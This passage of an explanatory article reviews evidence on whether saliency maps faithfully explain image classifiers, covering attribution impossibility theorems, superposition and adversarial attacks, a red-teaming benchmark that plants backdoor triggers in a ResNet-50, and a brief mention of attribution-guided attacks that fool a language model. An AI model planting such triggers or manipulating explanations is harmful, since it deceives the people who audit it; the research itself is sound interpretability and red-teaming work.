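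Deliberate manipulation matters mainly when the developer has a reason to deceive, but the theorem is also relevant to honest developers, because ordinary training doesn't control the model's slope in directions that lead away from the data. Anders and colleagues think this slope is essentially random, which would explain some of the noise in ordinary gradient maps.

### Whether the network used the highlighted region

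Suppose now that the map does describe the right function. To say that the network used a region usually means that the output would have been different if the region had been different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied when a score can support a claim like that. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A complete method satisfies completeness with a baseline, which can be a single image or a collection of images.
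- A linear method treats features separately when the model does. If $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score of feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must extend outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, which a black image normally does. The class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

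Consider a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether brightening pixel $j$ raises the output. Let Sens be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models for which the answer is yes, and Spec the lowest over all models for which it is no. For anyone who sees only the scores,

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$$

and tossing a coin already achieves 1.

The reason is that the score depends on the model's behaviour far from the image, which can compensate for anything that happens nearby. With one pixel and a black baseline, compare

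$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = \tfrac53 x - \tfrac83\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.6)$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ both equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 0.8 at $x = 0.8$, so every complete method gives the pixel a score of 0.8 in both. Brightening the pixel further raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$.

Worst-case results can overstate the problem for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for a very simple family of one-variable polynomials. For these polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from that of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result, for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features together and proves a positive result for this approach.

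The theorem doesn't apply to the input-gradient, because the input-gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues state that it always shows whether a feature matters within a sufficiently small neighbourhood. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the network, and for one image in the two-pixel network it was less than two 8-bit steps. The theorem doesn't apply to the FullGrad map either, because the map is neither complete nor linear. That doesn't mean the map does any better, and because it has no signs, it can't be used to answer the question about brightening a pixel.

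The simple gradient did worse in experiments than in theory. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether a pixel's score predicted the direction of the effect on the network's output, or whether that effect was unusually large. Every method was close to random guessing, including the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. On tabular data, such as credit applications, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. Changing single pixels is a harsh test because people read saliency maps by region, but the methods do assign scores to individual pixels.

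Their alternative is to test the network directly by changing the features and running it again. Suppose that a watermark covers ten pixels, and the output can't change faster than the pixels do. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would have a more than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output caused by 5% changes to the pixels, with no false alarms. That's a lot of computation for a watermark, but no saliency map comes with such a guarantee.

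### Knowing where but not what

A saliency map can correctly show that the network used a patch of snow without showing whether it used the colour, the texture, the brightness or something a person wouldn't notice. Even in the two-pixel network, one score can combine two different influences. The second pixel's derivative for logit A is −1, which is the sum of +1 through the first hidden unit and −2 through the second. If the hidden units stood for two concepts, increasing the pixel would raise logit A through one and lower it through the other, but the map would have a single number for both.

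In a large network the concepts may not even have units of their own. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them along directions that overlap. Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. Reading feature $j$ from the hidden layer $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

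The sum on the right is interference. If a layer with two dimensions stores "car", "horse" and "ship" along directions 120 degrees apart, each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Lowering the evidence for "horse" by 1 then raises the reading for "car" by 0.5, even though the picture has not become more like a car.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that attacks on the prediction exploit overlaps between features in superposition. In small artificial networks where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps, the attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. They then inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and attacked it with real images. One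 attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship", as the overlaps predicted. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and target was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one.

The narrow layer makes the strongest result somewhat artificial. With only two dimensions, an attack has few ways to raise "car" over "truck" without affecting the other classes in the predicted pattern. The network was also only 58.7% accurate. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under the weakest weight decay and rose to 0.79 as stronger weight decay forced the network to use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

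*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made the models easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers of adversarially trained ResNet18 networks more accurately, which suggests that their features overlap less. In the last block of layers, PGD attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method barely changed it. But attacked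 images also produce unfamiliar activity, which might take more features to describe even if interference between features didn't cause the error. There is good evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples, but how much it contributes in ordinary classifiers is unknown.

If the account is even partly right, a pixel map of an attacked image leaves out the most important part of the explanation. It can mark pixels that affect the "car" score without showing that they do so through a "horse" feature. FullGrad starts with terms for every channel but sums them into one map. Keeping the channels separate wouldn't fully solve the problem, because in superposition a channel doesn't correspond to a single feature.

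### Planted triggers

A practical way to test an explanation is to train the network to rely on a feature that the tester already knows. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 such features, called triggers, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They altered a small fraction of the training images and fine-tuned the network for two epochs, which lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points. Four triggers were small patches, four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects. A smiley emoji patch made the network classify images as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a fork in the picture made it classify them as "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

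The researchers tested saliency maps only on the patch triggers, whose location they knew exactly. They computed maps with 16 methods on 100 images containing a trigger, and correlated each map with the patch's true position. They repeated this on a VGG-19. Their baseline was an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Most methods did not clearly outperform it. The input-gradient, LIME and three other methods did modestly better on average, and only occlusion, an older method that covers part of the image, beat it consistently. FullGrad was not among the 16.

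The correlation is a strict measure. If a network recognised the emoji by its eyes alone, a map that highlighted only the eyes would be faithful but score poorly. More importantly, though, the test was easy in another respect, because the images already contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues point out that someone who has such images could just look at how the network classifies them.

Feature-synthesis tools don't need those images. They construct pictures that strongly activate a class and ideally resemble the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine such tools by asking 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options. Each tool's pictures were shown to 100 people, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The table shows the average results for each type of trigger, for three of the better tools and for all nine combined. Robust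 feature-level adversaries are patches made with an image generator, and SNAFUE searches for natural image patches that affect the network similarly.

| Pictures shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that maximise the class logit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

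People did far better than chance with patches and objects, but no better than chance with styles. This shows that synthesis can reveal a trigger to someone who has never seen it, which a saliency map can't do. It doesn't directly show that synthesis is better than saliency, because one test measured correlation with a location and the other measured people's guesses. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find with either kind of tool.

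### Whether maps help people predict the classifier

If a saliency map conveys a network's reasons, people who have studied some maps should be better at predicting the network's answers for new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants saw images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps, then predicted its answers for new images without maps. The usefulness score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no maps, so a score of 1 means the maps made no difference. A control group saw maps of what stands out visually in the image, which carry no information about the classifier.

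| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Input-gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky-and-wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and the saliency maps helped people notice this. By the last of three sessions, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. The maps also helped somewhat with a leaf-classification task that is hard for non-experts. They didn't help with an ImageNet classifier on a set of images, half of which it had misclassified. Grad-CAM, the most useful method for the husky-and-wolf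 classifier, had the lowest score on the ImageNet task.

We would expect this pattern if saliency maps show which part of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. Once a person knows that the network uses the background, "snow" is an easy guess. For an ordinary misclassified photograph, the map usually highlights the object, and the person still has to work out what the network detected in it. Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness tests did not predict which methods would be useful. Measures of a map's complexity, or of how hard it was to identify the highlighted features, predicted failures better.

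*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) concludes from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control maps lowered accuracy in two of the three tasks, but only by about 5%, which is weak evidence with roughly 30 people per group. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) warns that a map can also mislead when it doesn't match the user's question. For example, a person who wants to know why the network chose "wolf" over "husky" may be looking at a map for "wolf" alone.

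People's opinions of a map are a poor substitute for a test like Colin's. Bhusal and colleagues, for example, asked their students to answer rating questions adapted from a satisfaction scale, but did not ask them to make predictions.

### Whether maps reveal errors

Hospitals hope, more specifically, that a strange-looking saliency map will warn the doctor of a wrong answer. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then evaluated 303,768 decisions per model on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the models' reported findings were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

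They measured a map's plausibility by dividing the share of its total score that fell within the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. They compared this with the model's margin, which is how far the logit was above the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives results for the DenseNet with Grad-CAM. An AUC of 0.5 is again chance level. The last column shows the effect of adding the map to an error detector based on the model's confidence and fitted on NIH data.

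| Site | AUC of the map | AUC of the margin | Change from adding the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The map was informative only in Hanoi, where it made the detector worse. After accounting for the model's confidence, findings with more plausible maps were wrong slightly more often at the NIH, so the detector learned to distrust plausible maps. In Hanoi, the opposite was true. For both models and all three sites, the study rules out an improvement of more than 0.011. Grad-CAM passed the usual randomisation check on both models, so passing that check evidently doesn't make a map useful for spotting errors.

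Checking whether a map falls on the chest is a crude test, and a radiologist might notice something subtler. But the result held for the DenseNet's LIME and SHAP maps, whose plausibility also became informative only in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think maps might be useful for monitoring. The typical map for several individual findings changed between hospitals, so a shift in the maps could show that a model is now working on different data, but not whether it has become less accurate.

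### Using a map to design an experiment

Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of this and still find the maps useful. The husky-and-wolf study was a success, and so was Rattenberry's X-ray experiment, in which FullGrad located the watermark the network was using. In both cases, the network relied on something compact or obvious that a person could name at once. Casper and colleagues mention that researchers have also used attribution to guide a local search for text that fools a language model. The researchers could check whether the altered text worked by running the model on it, so the attribution didn't have to describe the model's reasoning correctly.

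The same approach works for the wolf in the snow:

1. Look at maps of several wolves and state a specific hypothesis, such as that snow behind an animal raises the logit for "wolf" relative to "husky".
2. Replace the snow with grass in new photographs of wolves, and put snow behind huskies, leaving the animals untouched.
3. As a control, make equally large changes to the background that leave the snow as snow, for example by swapping in a different snowy field.
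4. Compare how far the logit difference moves in each case.

If the difference changes with the snow but hardly changes in the control, that is good evidence that the network responds to snow, even if the saliency map that suggested this is unfaithful. The control matters because edited images, like images with pixels removed, are unfamiliar to the network. The experiment can also test which features of the background the network used, not only which region, by varying colour and texture separately. For a single photograph, it shows whether the network would still have chosen "wolf" without the snow.

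A negative result is harder to interpret, because if removing the snow changes nothing, the network may have ignored the snow, or the animal's shape may have been enough by itself. A map with no bright spot over a feature is even weaker evidence that the network ignored it. Most of the methods in Casper's benchmark did poorly at picking out a trigger that was present in the image, and Anders showed that a developer can make a map display whatever they like. A hospital that wants to know whether its classifier uses a watermark should therefore remove the watermark and run the classifier again, even if the map is dark there.
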